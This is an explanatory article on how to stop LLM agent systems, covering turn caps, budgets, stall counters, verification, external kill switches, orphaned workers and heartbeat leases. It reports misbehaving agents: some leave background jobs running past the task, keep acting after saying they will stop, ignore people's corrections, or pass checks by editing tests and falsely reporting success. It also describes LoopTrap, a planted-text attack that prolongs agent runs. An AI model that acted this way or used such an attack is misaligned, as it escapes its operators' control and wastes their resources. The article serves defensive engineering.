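The correction matters because nine days had been the most striking number in the case. The project also maintains *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*, a page of proposed corrections based on checking the paper against its logs. A loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost unless one also knows how fast it runs and what each pass costs. Even by the original figures, the loop in this case was cheap. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn, the model reads seven times as many tokens in only 20 turns. The accounting agent did its damage in less time than the corrected exchange took.

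Shapira and colleagues report that scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the exchange. With a more reliable scheduler, the conversation might have lasted longer than an hour, or the agents might still have ended it when they did.

The processes the agents left running are more worrying than the conversation. During the relay, Flux created another scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. This job and Ash's two scripts turned brief requests into permanent activity on the owner's machines. Someone watching only the chat would have seen a report that the task was done. The scripts may use few or no model tokens, so a token bill might not reveal them either.

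A separate test in the same study shows why an agent may continue after saying it will stop. A researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered each time someone new wrote to it. The software started a new turn for every incoming message, regardless of what Ash had announced, and Ash had no way to block the messages.

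The study also contains evidence that agents do not always keep running when they can. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents used the scheduler to work independently. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask people for detailed instructions. Most of their actions began with a human request, and two of the four attempts to create a loop ended within minutes. The researchers had given the agents unusually broad access, against OpenClaw's security recommendations. They set out to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often each one occurs.

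### Text written to keep an agent working

An attacker can prolong an agent's work without chatting with it. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether text in a web page, document or tool could interfere with how an agent judges whether it has finished. In the paper's threat model, the attacker cannot change the agent's code or see its standing instructions, and must prepare the text before the agent encounters it.

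They designed ten types of text. Some misstate how much of the task is complete. Others appeal to authority or to the effort already spent, add endless checks or prerequisites, or reward the agent for continuing. None of them needs to change the agent's answer or make it take a forbidden action, so a safeguard that checks only for harmful outputs could miss them.

The researchers built eight single agents, each with a different model, and gave them 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search. They adapted each type of text to each task and ran every combination five times, for a total of 3,000 attacked runs per model. Their main measure is the number of steps an agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes without an attack. An agent that normally takes 6 steps but takes 15 under attack scores 2.5.

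With these fixed texts, the average was 2.33. In the results table, the models ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. But according to the paper's text, Gemini 3 Pro was the most resistant model and GPT-4o the most vulnerable, so the paper's ranking of the models is unreliable. For Kimi K2 Thinking, three of the ten types of text made runs slightly shorter on average.

Xu and colleagues then automated the attack. Their program, also called LoopTrap, first gives an agent four trivial questions, each with and without a short manipulation, and measures which kind of manipulation delays it most. It uses the results to write a text for that agent and task. The program saves a reusable version of each successful attempt and uses a diagnosis of each failure to revise the next one. The average rose to 3.57 times the normal number of steps, and the maximum was 25 times.

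Tasks with a checkable answer were somewhat less vulnerable. Text that imitated an authoritative instruction multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. History was the most vulnerable category overall. Xu and colleagues explain that a mathematical result gives the agent an objective reason to stop, whereas a history question can always support more research.

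The paper's averages show runs that were longer but not endless, though it describes the threat as unbounded computation. Three or four times the usual number of steps is a nuisance for a short question and expensive for a task that already takes hours. Xu and colleagues measured 3.93 times the tokens for 3.57 times the steps. Because the history is resent at each step, the tokens a model reads might be expected to grow with the square of the number of steps, which would have meant almost 13 times the tokens. The runs may have been too short for the growing history to dominate, since the standing instructions make up much of the prompt in a short run.

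This study used simulated tools that generated plausible results for each task. This kept broken links and changed web pages from distorting the comparison, and it suited a study that measured steps rather than correct answers. But the numbers may not carry over to a commercial agent with real search results, filters against malicious text and its own limits. Newer models have since replaced several of the eight tested.

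The main experiments did not include an orchestrator with workers either. In such a system, the effect could multiply. If manipulated text multiplied both the number of orchestrator rounds and the steps per worker by 2.33, the workers would make about 5.4 times as many calls. But the manipulated page might never reach the orchestrator, which often receives only a worker's summary. It would take an experiment to determine which effect is larger.

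Forcepoint simulated a related problem, in which a source keeps supplying new topics to investigate. According to SC Media, a research agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A version with a call budget, a limit on search depth and an automatic cut-off made one call for $0.02.

Forcepoint capped the demonstration at 500 calls and assumed a price of $0.02 for each, so the ratio of 500 to 1 doesn't measure the danger. A cap of 5,000 would have produced a ratio of 5,000 to 1. The unprotected agent did keep following topics for as long as the demonstration allowed. But the test doesn't show that the protected agent did its job, and one lookup may be too few for useful research. Forcepoint used a simulated source and told SC Media that it had not yet seen this scenario in the real world.

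The simulation follows a scenario from the 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Unbounded consumption, meaning the use of computing resources without proper limits, rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth. In OWASP's example, the first turn of a session costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. If the cost rose evenly, the whole session would cost around $25. Many such sessions at once could cost hundreds of dollars without any single request exceeding a limit.

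Unbounded consumption is a wider category than runaway loops. According to SC Media, it includes attackers who run up charges with a stolen access key, prompts that make a model reason at great length before answering, and mass querying to copy a model's abilities. It can also involve storage. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent kept a growing file of its conversations with someone who was not its owner, and about ten emails with large attachments disabled the mail server. OWASP's new ranking therefore reflects concern about many ways to exhaust a budget or a server, and does not measure how often agents fail to stop.

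## Which stopping rules work, and where must they be placed?

The most dependable way to end an agent loop is a counter that the model cannot change. Suppose the harness allows an agent 20 turns, subtracts one before each model call, and stops calling the model once no turns are left. The loop then makes at most 20 passes, whatever the model, a web page or another agent returns. Computer scientists use the same argument to prove that ordinary programs terminate: a whole number that falls on every pass must eventually reach zero.

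The guarantee holds only if each pass ends. If a tool waits for a reply from a dead server, the counter may stay at 13 indefinitely. Every model call and tool call therefore needs its own time limit. OpenAI's agent toolkit can raise an error when a tool overruns its limit. The *LangGraph integration* from Temporal, whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes, offers timeouts for whole steps of an agent's work. If each of the 20 passes can take at most seven minutes, including retries, the run ends within 140 minutes.

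### Turn caps and their defaults

A turn cap stops any loop whose passes it counts, including loops nobody foresaw. It doesn't limit what happens within a turn. In a LangChain forum thread, the user nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching its recursion limit of 50. LangGraph counts supersteps, and one superstep can include several parallel tool calls. A cap also cuts off slow but useful work.

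The main agent libraries all offer some limit, but they count different things and respond differently when a run reaches it. The table draws on LangChain's LangGraph documentation and its reference page for *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, OpenAI's release notes, and the settings that CrewAI and AutoGen documented in 2025.

| Software | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
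| LangGraph for JavaScript | Supersteps in one run | 25 | The library raises an error |
| LangChain's model-call limit | Model calls in one run or one conversation | No limit | The run ends, or the library raises an error if the developer chose that |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 | The library raises an error or returns a message the developer prepared |
| CrewAI (2025) | One agent's iterations on a task | 20 | The agent must give its best answer so far |
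| AutoGen teams (2025) | Turns taken by the team | No limit for most teams, 20 for a Magentic-One team | The team returns its messages and a reason for stopping |

The figure of 25 is not reliable for developers who use LangGraph from Python. LangChain's *recursion_limit* reference page gives the same number for the company's core Python library, but a function built on top of that library can set its own limit. In March 2026, LangChain changed the limit for `create_agent`, its standard function for building an agent. Developers can also turn off OpenAI's default limit by setting `max_turns` to `None`.

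LangChain has a separate limit on tool calls, which is unset by default. When a run reaches the limit, LangChain's listed default is "continue", which lets the agent keep calling the model. The limit therefore doesn't necessarily end the loop, and a developer who wants a hard bound needs to cap model calls as well.

In OpenAI's toolkit, one agent can hand the conversation to another within the same run, and the turn count continues. The turn cap would therefore stop two agents that keep passing a task back and forth, as in the LlamaIndex user's arithmetic example. But when one agent calls another as a tool, the called agent starts its own run with a separate count.

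A limit can also be set in the wrong layer of the software. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment* (October 2025), the LangChain user rkauf described setting a limit of 100 in an application's code. It worked on the user's own computer, but the deployed version still stopped at 25, and changing an environment variable did not help. Stopping too early is annoying but cheap. If a deployment ignored a limit set below the default, the developer might not notice until the bill arrived. A developer can check which limit applies by deploying a test program written to loop endlessly and seeing when it stops.

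### Deadlines and budgets

Deadlines catch failures that a turn counter misses, such as a process that hangs in the middle of a turn. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes an open-source orchestrator for coding agents in which each task can have a deadline, checked at regular intervals. The orchestrator issues a warning as the deadline approaches. Once the deadline passes, it marks the task as failed and leaves a note for the next agent that the earlier attempt failed because it ran out of time, not because of a code error.

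If a task blocks the orchestrator's own tick loop, no deadline check runs until the block ends, so a deadline is more dependable when a separate process enforces it. Deadlines also do little against fast spending. A one-hour deadline would not have stopped the accounting agent that ran up the $50,000 bill. Deadlines can also stop tasks that are working properly when a provider's service is slow.

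A budget limits tokens or money directly. A money budget catches some mistakes that a turn cap misses, such as a routing error that sends every task to the most expensive model. Bernstein adds up spending across a whole run, warns at 80% of the budget, prepares to shut down non-essential work at 95%, and stops at 100%. But it sets no budget by default, and it treats a budget of zero as unlimited, so someone who enters zero to prevent all spending will instead remove the limit.

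Spending can exceed even a strict budget, because a provider charges for requests already under way. If 20 workers each have a $1 request in progress when spending reaches the limit, the final bill can exceed the limit by up to $20. A harness can avoid this by setting aside the maximum price of each request before sending it and releasing the unused part afterwards. A token budget also doesn't cover background scripts like the ones Ash left running.

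Bernstein also limits how many agents can run at once, and lowers that limit when more than 20% of recent tasks have failed. This slows down a system that starts a new agent after every error. Limiting concurrent agents caps the rate of spending but not the total, since five agents at a time can still run forever.

### Repetition and lack of progress

Counters, deadlines and budgets end a run regardless of how the task is going. Developers can also try to detect when an agent is wasting turns, which could end a bad run much sooner.

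A duplicate-call check compares each tool call with recent ones and intervenes if the tool and arguments match. It would catch the Bisheng function's repeated request for an unavailable tool, but it would miss an agent that searches for "Acme annual report 2019" and then for "2019 Acme yearly report". It would also misfire on a programming agent that correctly runs the same tests after every edit.

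It helps to compare the results as well as the calls. A narrow rule against making the same call after the same error would target the uncorrected retries that Jha and colleagues found without affecting the programming agent. Calls that wait for an outside event need an exception and are better limited by a deadline, because a status check may return "still running" ten times before it returns "done".

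No-progress detection checks whether something that matters to the task has changed. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a position paper on designing agent loops, gives an example. An agent writes tests for a program, and a tool measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. On each turn, the agent picks the least-covered file, writes one test and measures coverage again. The loop stops when coverage is complete, after two turns without improvement, or at a maximum number of turns. If coverage goes from 62% to 68%, 71%, 71% and 71%, the second rule ends the run.

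This rule catches an agent that produces varied but useless work, which a duplicate check would miss. But an agent could raise coverage without improving the program by writing tests that run the code and check nothing. The rule also wrongly stops agents on problems where progress is invisible for a long time. An agent looking for the cause of a rare crash may rule out nine explanations before finding the right one, while the number of failing tests stays the same.

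It may be better to try a warning before stopping the run. In the DNA-sequencing system described earlier, a reminder ended most of the repetitive loops. That is a small sample from one model, but a warning does little harm when a hard limit will still stop the run if the loop continues.

### Magentic-One's stall counter

Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, was an early system that put no-progress detection in the orchestrator. Before each step, the orchestrator records in a progress ledger whether the team has satisfied the request, whether it is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

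Ordinary code then updates a stall counter. In AutoGen's version, the counter rises by one when the ledger shows repetition or no progress, and falls by one, to a minimum of zero, when the ledger shows progress. When the counter reaches three, the default threshold, the orchestrator revises its facts and plan, and the counter returns to zero. If the team stalls twice, makes progress once and then stalls twice more, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and triggers a new plan.

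The gradual counter tolerates an occasional bad step, but it does not guarantee that the run will end. If the ledger reports progress on every second step, the counter alternates between one and zero and never reaches three. A language model fills in the ledger, so text that misstates how much of the task is complete, like some of the attacks in LoopTrap, could keep the counter low. A new plan also restarts the work rather than ending it. In AutoGen's version, the cap of 20 turns bounds the run.

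Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, keeps this design. It lets developers limit the number of stalls, the total number of rounds, and the number of times the orchestrator may start over. The limit on starting over prevents the orchestrator from looping endlessly by making new plans.

### Checking the result

The main defence against agents that stop too early is an independent check that the work is correct, which none of these rules provides. When the agent tries to finish, the harness runs the check and sends the agent back if the work fails.

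Macedo ranks such checks on five levels. The strongest is a deterministic test, such as whether a program exits without an error. The second is rules that code can apply to a text, such as a required format, and the third is evidence that takes time to arrive, such as a customer's response. The fourth is a second model's score of the result. A person's approval comes last because Macedo counts it as supervision, not automated verification. The ranking is about how well a loop can run unattended, so it does not imply that a person's judgement is worse than a model's.

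Macedo also classified fifty loops from the Loop Library, a public catalogue of instructions for coding agents. Half relied mainly on deterministic checks and a fifth on rules, while 22% relied on a model as judge. These are written designs that people chose to publish, so they show what some practitioners recommended in 2026 but not how well the loops worked.

An agent can pass a check without doing the work, for example by editing the test or writing the expected answer into the program. Macedo recommends a second set of tests that the agent never works against. A test should also fail before the repair and pass afterwards, because a test that has never failed may not detect anything. If a model has to be the judge, Macedo argues that it should be a different model from the one that did the work and should not share its context. A model that grades its own work can give it rising scores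 even when it isn't improving.

Bernstein's software has a simple check for false reports of completion. Before an agent starts, the software records the latest commit, which is a saved version of the code. If the agent reports success without a new commit, the software resumes it once and tells it to either commit its work or explain why no commit was needed. A new commit shows that something changed, but not that the change is correct.

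The retry happens at most once, and developers cannot raise that limit. The limit matters because a check that sends work back creates another loop. If no result could pass, perhaps because the test has a bug, an agent with unlimited attempts would never finish. Verification reduces early stopping only by giving the agent a reason to continue, so it always needs a hard limit on the number of attempts.

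### Naming how a run ended

A run that has stopped still has to tell its caller why. Otherwise an outer loop may treat every ending except success as an error and start again. Macedo's scheme has five end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. A technical failure deserves its own name too. Each calls for a different response:

| How the run ended | Sensible response from the caller |
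|---|---|
| Succeeded, or found nothing to do | Accept the result and don't repeat the task |
| Failed because of a technical error | Retry a fixed number of times if the cause may be temporary |
| Stalled | Change the plan or the worker, also a fixed number of times |
| Out of turns, time or money | Return what exists; continue only with a new allowance |
| Blocked | Ask a person for the missing decision, access or information |

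Products differ in how clearly they report that an agent stopped at a limit. Devin's *Changelog (Next)* (2026) records a new stop reason, `max_turn_requests`, for when the coding agent reaches its request limit. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer replace the turn-limit error with a prepared final answer, and the example in OpenAI's guide begins "I couldn't finish within the turn limit". A person will understand that message, but an orchestrator's code may detect only that the worker returned a final output, and count the task as done.

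Code should assign the label for why a run ended wherever it can. The harness can check whether a counter reached zero, whereas a model asked why it stopped might wrongly report success. The "blocked" label is harder to assign in code, since often only the model has the information that a password is missing or a request is ambiguous.

### When limits multiply

A cap on each agent's turns gives weak protection when agents can start other agents. Suppose a system has three levels, every agent is capped at 20 turns, and each agent on the upper two levels starts one new agent per turn. The system can then use up to 8,420 turns in total without any agent exceeding its cap.

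- The orchestrator takes 20 turns and starts 20 workers.
- Those workers take 20 turns each, which makes 400, and start 400 agents of their own.
- The agents on the lowest level take 20 turns each, which makes 8,000.

The total is 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 turns by 421 agents, and no agent has exceeded its limit. A fourth level would add 160,000 turns. With three levels but two new agents per turn, the total would be 20 + 800 + 32,000 = 32,820.

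Lowering the cap to 10 turns per agent shrinks the first example to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 turns. But a cap that low may prevent each agent from finishing its task, and the total still depends on how many agents each one starts.

Limiting depth also solves only part of the problem. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes how a tool for building ordinary web applications ends workflows that are too far down a chain in which each workflow starts the next. This stops an endless chain, but it doesn't stop one workflow from starting 1,000 others directly, because the depth is then only one. Macedo recommends capping the multiplied total and banning any inner loop from calling the loop that started it.

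The more direct solution is a single budget for the whole tree. The harness starts one counter at, say, 200 and reduces it by one for every model call by any agent. The tree can then make at most 200 calls, compared with the 8,420 that separate caps allow. This meets Hou and colleagues' requirement because the limit covers every path through the system, including those the developer did not foresee.

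The simplest version is a common pool that all agents draw from, but one runaway worker can use it up before the others finish. The harness also has to check and reduce the counter in a single operation. Otherwise two workers could both see that one turn remains and both take it.

Dividing the budget protects the workers from each other. Suppose the orchestrator gives 40 turns to each of four workers and keeps 40. Their first round of work might go like this:

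| Agent | Received or kept | Used | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Worker B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Worker C | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Worker D | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Orchestrator | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The agents have used 116 turns, and the 84 left over go back to the orchestrator. Worker B ran out of turns and returned an unfinished result. If that result looks promising, the orchestrator can give B another 30 turns and still have 54. If a worker starts agents of its own, their turns come out of its 40, so turns used plus turns available always equal 200, at any depth.

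The harness must do this accounting, since an orchestrator that could write to the counter could also refill it. The harness must also recover a crashed worker's unused turns and reserve a few turns for the orchestrator's final answer. Otherwise, four workers could finish their research and leave no turns for combining it. Turns are a crude unit because a late turn with a long history costs much more than an early one. A shared budget in tokens or money works the same way and tracks the cost better.

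### Do tight limits prevent good work?

One objection to these stopping rules is that some valuable tasks take a very long time. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. A ten-turn limit would be far too low for such a project. A rule that stops after two rounds without measurable progress might also end it too early, because a proof attempt may show little progress until its central idea works.

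The objection holds against low default limits for ambitious projects, but not against limits in general. An 88-hour run fits within a 100-hour deadline and a large fixed budget. The size of a limit must therefore be based on the value of the task, and hitting the limit should not destroy the work.

Agents currently sometimes lose work when they reach a turn or step limit. The user who reached the turn limit in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* could not retrieve the last tool result, and nirgi understood that LangGraph's error also discards the partial answer. LangChain's guide *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a program can check how many steps remain and return its current state before they run out. An agent with 20 turns could stop searching at turn 17 and use the rest to write up what it has found.

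Checkpoints save the state of a run so that it can resume later. OpenAI's guide lists three outside services for this, including Temporal's, for runs that have to survive long waits and restarts. A checkpoint must include the remaining budget. If it saves the conversation but not the counter, every restart resets the budget, and a runaway loop can resume with its full allowance. LangChain's model-call limit addresses part of this problem, because its count for a conversation persists from one run to the next.

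With checkpoints in place, a budget can be renewed. A project might receive 200 turns, pause, and receive another 200 only if a person or a fixed rule approves. For a repair job with 30 failing tests, the rule could require the number of failing tests to drop by at least one before each renewal. That allows at most 30 renewals, or 6,200 turns including the first 200. The argument is the same as for the turn counter, with failing tests in place of turns, and it holds only if the agent cannot change the tests. A mathematical proof has no such measure of progress, so someone has to look at the partial results and decide whether to approve more turns.

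The size of the first allowance is mostly a matter of engineering judgement. A falling counter is mathematically guaranteed to end a loop, but OpenAI's 10 turns, Magentic-One's three stalls, Macedo's two unproductive rounds and Bernstein's 80% warning are conventions that suit some tasks and not others. Macedo did not run any loops under a measured budget.

The evidence is better for telling an agent about its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web under a fixed allowance of tool calls. A larger allowance alone soon stopped improving results, but showing the agent how many calls remained helped it use the extra ones. That finding is about how well agents use a budget. The displayed number can't serve as a stopping rule because the model can ignore it, so the harness still has to refuse the next call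 when the budget reaches zero.

Developers could use their own records to set a turn cap somewhat above what nearly all successful runs of a task have needed, then check whether the runs it cuts off would have succeeded with more turns. Macedo proposes measuring the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification. If a loop spends $40 and five changes pass, each costs an average of $8. If the next $40 yields one more, the average rises to about $13, but that last change cost $40. The developer can then decide whether another change would be worth that much.

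## Who can stop a running system from outside?

Sometimes an operator has to stop a run that is doing the wrong thing, even though it is still within its turn, time and money limits. An orchestrator can handle some of these cases. In the *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) system, the orchestrator can cancel a worker that keeps hitting the same error. The software then kills the worker's process, frees its slot and marks the task as cancelled, but keeps the entry for later audit.

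This only helps while the orchestrator itself works properly. If it is stuck waiting for a reply, it can't cancel anything. If a web page has misled it, it may keep a harmful worker running, and if it has crashed, its workers may carry on without it. So something else must also be able to halt the run. The voice assistant in *AnovaX* (2026) has a simple version of this, a "janitor" thread that checks the running agents every half second and kills any that have exceeded their time limit. As with deadlines, a separate process is safer than a thread, which stops when its program crashes.

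Telling agents to stop is much less effective than stopping them directly. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist, each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before someone stepped in to end it.

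A full stop from outside has six steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Suspend new actions.
3. Cancel the workers, including any that other workers started.
4. Revoke the credentials that give the agents access to files, accounts and services.
5. Find and resolve half-finished actions.
6. Record the state of the run, so that someone can investigate or resume it.

An operator who stops the workers before suspending the orchestrator may see them restart. According to *Sub agents*, a page in Cloudflare's developer documentation, a forced stop ends a worker immediately, but the worker restarts the next time another agent calls it.

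### What a monitor needs to record

A monitor that reads traces can detect only what the traces contain. Each entry should identify the agent that acted, the parent that started it, the task, the remaining budget, the action and its effect. The parent shows which workers belong to a run, and the task shows whether anyone still needs the work. The action and the effect need separate fields because a payment request can fail, or succeed after the agent has stopped waiting for a reply. Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, because two workers with the same model and instructions would otherwise look the same in the log.

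The records also have to survive a crash. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents an experimental design for a recorder that accepts a worker's record even if the worker's parent never reports. After 24 hours by default, the recorder links the worker to a placeholder for the missing parent. Workers with the same missing parent share a placeholder, so an investigator can still see that they belonged together.

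### A rule for work that continues after the answer

A monitor can apply rules to these records. AgentScope, the tool presented in *Diagnosing with Insights*, has one for a "termination miss", which occurs when an agent gives its final answer and then keeps working. AgentScope first converts the trace into a graph of steps, with notes on each step's purpose, its action and any sign that the work is finished. The rule reports a violation if

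- the trace contains a final answer,
- at least one step by the agent comes after it, and
- a language model judges that the later steps continue the activity, for example through more reasoning or tool calls.

The rule would flag a worker that reports an invoice total at step 9 and then searches for the same invoice at steps 10 and 11. It would miss an agent that never gives a final answer. That case needs other rules, such as the one for step loops. A monitor also has to track which task each step belongs to, or it could flag the start of a new task as a failure to stop.

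In a test on 303 traces with planted failures of ten kinds, AgentScope found the exact step where the failure occurred in 28% to 35% of traces, depending on the model and on whether it also received the correct solution. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, it came within three steps in about half of the traces. It named the right kind of failure in 42% to 46%. A language model that read the whole trace at once found the exact step in less than 4% of traces and named the right kind of failure in 18% to 21%. A model that went through the trace step by step located at most 18% of the failures.

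AgentScope is clearly better than these alternatives, but it is still wrong more often than right. The scores cover all ten kinds of failure together, so they don't show how well the termination-miss rule works alone. Every trace contained a failure, so the scores don't measure false alarms on healthy runs. The analysis took from about 25 seconds for a trace with 4 steps to 750 seconds for one with 120. That is acceptable for investigating a run afterward, but AgentScope is too slow and unreliable to decide on its own whether to stop a run in progress.

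Ordinary code can do much to stop this particular failure. The harness can mark a task as closed when it accepts the final answer, and refuse any later tool call for that task.

### Alerts and circuit breakers

An alert tells someone about a problem, while a circuit breaker automatically halts a run that crosses a threshold. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports that Forcepoint recommends circuit breakers to contain agents' costs. An alert does little good unless someone reads it in time, and the accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up its bill in less than an hour. But a circuit breaker that trips by mistake can ruin hours of good work, far more than the few minutes lost to a false alert.

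Elina (2026), in *Maat*, measured how often false halts happen in one system. Maat checks each handover between agents against fixed rules, such as the largest discount a contract allows. In "warn" mode it records a violation and lets the work continue, and in "intervene" mode it can halt the run. Elina tested it on six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with planted errors.

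Maat halted 94 of the 174 runs in intervene mode. Elina reviewed every halt and found that 45 had stopped a planted error, 13 had stopped an error that nobody had planted, and one was a legitimate referral. The other 35 (37% of the halts) had stopped correct work. If these halts count as failed work, the workflows did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six cases.

Bugs in the checker caused the false halts. In 22 of these halts, a circuit breaker had kept its state from earlier trials, which triggered stricter checks that rejected good work. In a separate test, the circuit breaker never tripped on a healthy system and always tripped on one that kept failing. A circuit breaker can therefore pass its own test and still cause false halts when it interacts with other checks. Elina has since fixed the bugs, but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

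Elina recommends starting in warn mode to see what the rules would have blocked. Another option is to suspend new actions and keep the workers' state while a person reviews the evidence, so that a false alarm delays the run instead of ending it. Automatic halts make the most sense when code can establish the reason for stopping, such as an exhausted budget or a tool call for a closed task.

### When "cancelled" does not mean stopped

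Even a correct decision to stop may come too late for actions already under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop functions of six agent frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled to the caller. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread. Some of them cancelled other kinds of tools cleanly, so the same stop command may work for one tool and fail for another.

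Pausing had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel action in the same step still ran during the pause. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, in which the pause took effect only from the next superstep. All 577 actions in the same superstep as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later supersteps did.

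Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework. Every action that affects the outside world has to pass through the gate, which refuses the action if someone has stopped the run. The gate blocked every violation in Khan's tests and added about a millisecond to each write. The gate can't stop a tool that has a direct route to a service, so developers have to close those routes first. Khan designed the small test programs to expose these failures, so the results show that the failures can happen but not how often they do in practice.

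### Orphaned workers

An orphaned worker is one that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. Reid and colleagues call such workers "unauthorised sub-agent instances" and propose three controls. The first is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator signals its workers to stop when it shuts down, and they pass the signal on to any agents they started. The second is a limit on how long each agent can run, and the third is a set of caps on the number of agents, their API calls and the resources they use.

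Recursive shutdown is the fastest of these when it works, but a crashed orchestrator can't send the shutdown signal. A separate supervisor with its own list of parents and workers could send it instead. A time limit needs no signal, but it has to allow for the longest legitimate task, so an orphaned worker may run for hours. Caps limit the damage orphaned workers do but don't stop them.

Workers are sometimes designed to outlive the program that started them. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background process owns the agents' sessions, which continue when the user's program disconnects. This is useful for long tasks, but it means that closing the window doesn't stop the work. The background process records each agent's parent, and a supervisor could use these records to find everything it needs to cancel.

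Restarts can also undo a stop. According to OpenClaw's documentation, recently interrupted workers resume automatically after its central process restarts, even if someone killed that process abruptly. An operator who kills the process in an emergency should therefore cancel the workers' tasks before starting it again. OpenClaw also stops counting unfinished runs as active after two hours, or longer if the run has a longer time limit. This corrects the list of active workers, but a worker missing from the list may still be running.

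### Leases and heartbeats

A lease is permission to run that expires unless something renews it. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a process is still running. When the two are combined, a worker loses its permission once the heartbeats stop, so no stop message has to reach it. The idea predates LLM agents, and Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, traces it to Gray and Cheriton's work on distributed computer systems.

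In Deochake's version, the orchestrator regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the current time period. A worker must present a recent heartbeat whenever it uses a protected service. The service checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. If the orchestrator sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and services accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, a worker loses access within 40 seconds after the orchestrator stops, plus any clock error.

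Deochake tested this with five workers that used GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary access tokens valid for an hour, the workers made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after Deochake killed the orchestrator. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The workers made about four calls per second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by stopping the workers sooner. At that rate, an hour-long token would have allowed about 14,000 calls.

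### An orchestrator crashes with three workers active

Suppose an orchestrator and three workers handle a company's purchasing. Worker A places orders, worker B corrects a supplier record every ten seconds, and worker C runs a web search every five seconds in a loop with no limit. The orchestrator crashes at 10:00:00. C's next search is due at 10:00:02 and B's next correction at 10:00:05.

Without leases, all three workers keep running. At 10:00:30, A sends an order that the supplier's system takes 30 seconds to process. A receives the confirmation and writes a report that no process reads. By the time an engineer restarts the orchestrator at 10:10, B has changed another 60 records and C has run another 120 searches. The new orchestrator has no list of the old workers, so it starts the task again with three new ones. Two workers now edit the same records, and a new worker places A's order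 a second time.

Suppose each worker has a one-minute lease, which the orchestrator renews every 20 seconds. A gate checks the lease before every model call and tool call.

| Worker | Last renewal | Lease expires | Actions after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:59:45 | 10:00:45 | 1 order, which the supplier completes at 10:01:00 |
| B | 9:59:50 | 10:00:50 | 5 corrections |
| C | 9:59:55 | 10:00:55 | 11 searches |

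No worker can start anything new after 10:00:55, even if nobody has noticed the crash. But A's order still goes through, because the supplier received it before the lease expired, and the expiry doesn't cancel actions already taken.

The gate has to cover model calls too. In another of Deochake's tests, a worker that had lost access kept attempting tool calls. The tool calls all failed, but such a worker can still spend money on model calls.

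A shorter lease would allow fewer actions after a crash but would also cut off more healthy workers. With a ten-second lease, an orchestrator that was busy for eleven seconds would lose all its workers. In Deochake's simulation, a tenth of all heartbeats were lost. Services wrongly refused 1.11% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, and 0.15% when the limit was 30 seconds.

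Lease times can also add up when workers start agents of their own. If a worker renewed such an agent's one-minute lease just before its own lease expired, the agent could run for almost two minutes after the crash. Each further level could add another minute. A supervisor can prevent this by never letting an agent's lease end later than the lease of the agent above it. In Deochake's test of 49 agents on four levels, the delay did not grow with depth, and all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds.

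A stuck or misled orchestrator is harder to handle than a dead one because it may keep sending heartbeats. Deochake's system doesn't detect such faults and relies on something else to shut the orchestrator down. An outside supervisor must therefore be able to refuse renewals, for example when the run has crossed a limit or a person has ordered a stop.

### Half-finished actions

After the crash, the new orchestrator has to find out what happened to A's order before it places another. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends checking with the service that carries out an action before resending a request whose outcome is uncertain. It also recommends keeping each task's state outside the workers' conversations and reporting a cancellation as complete only once it is confirmed.

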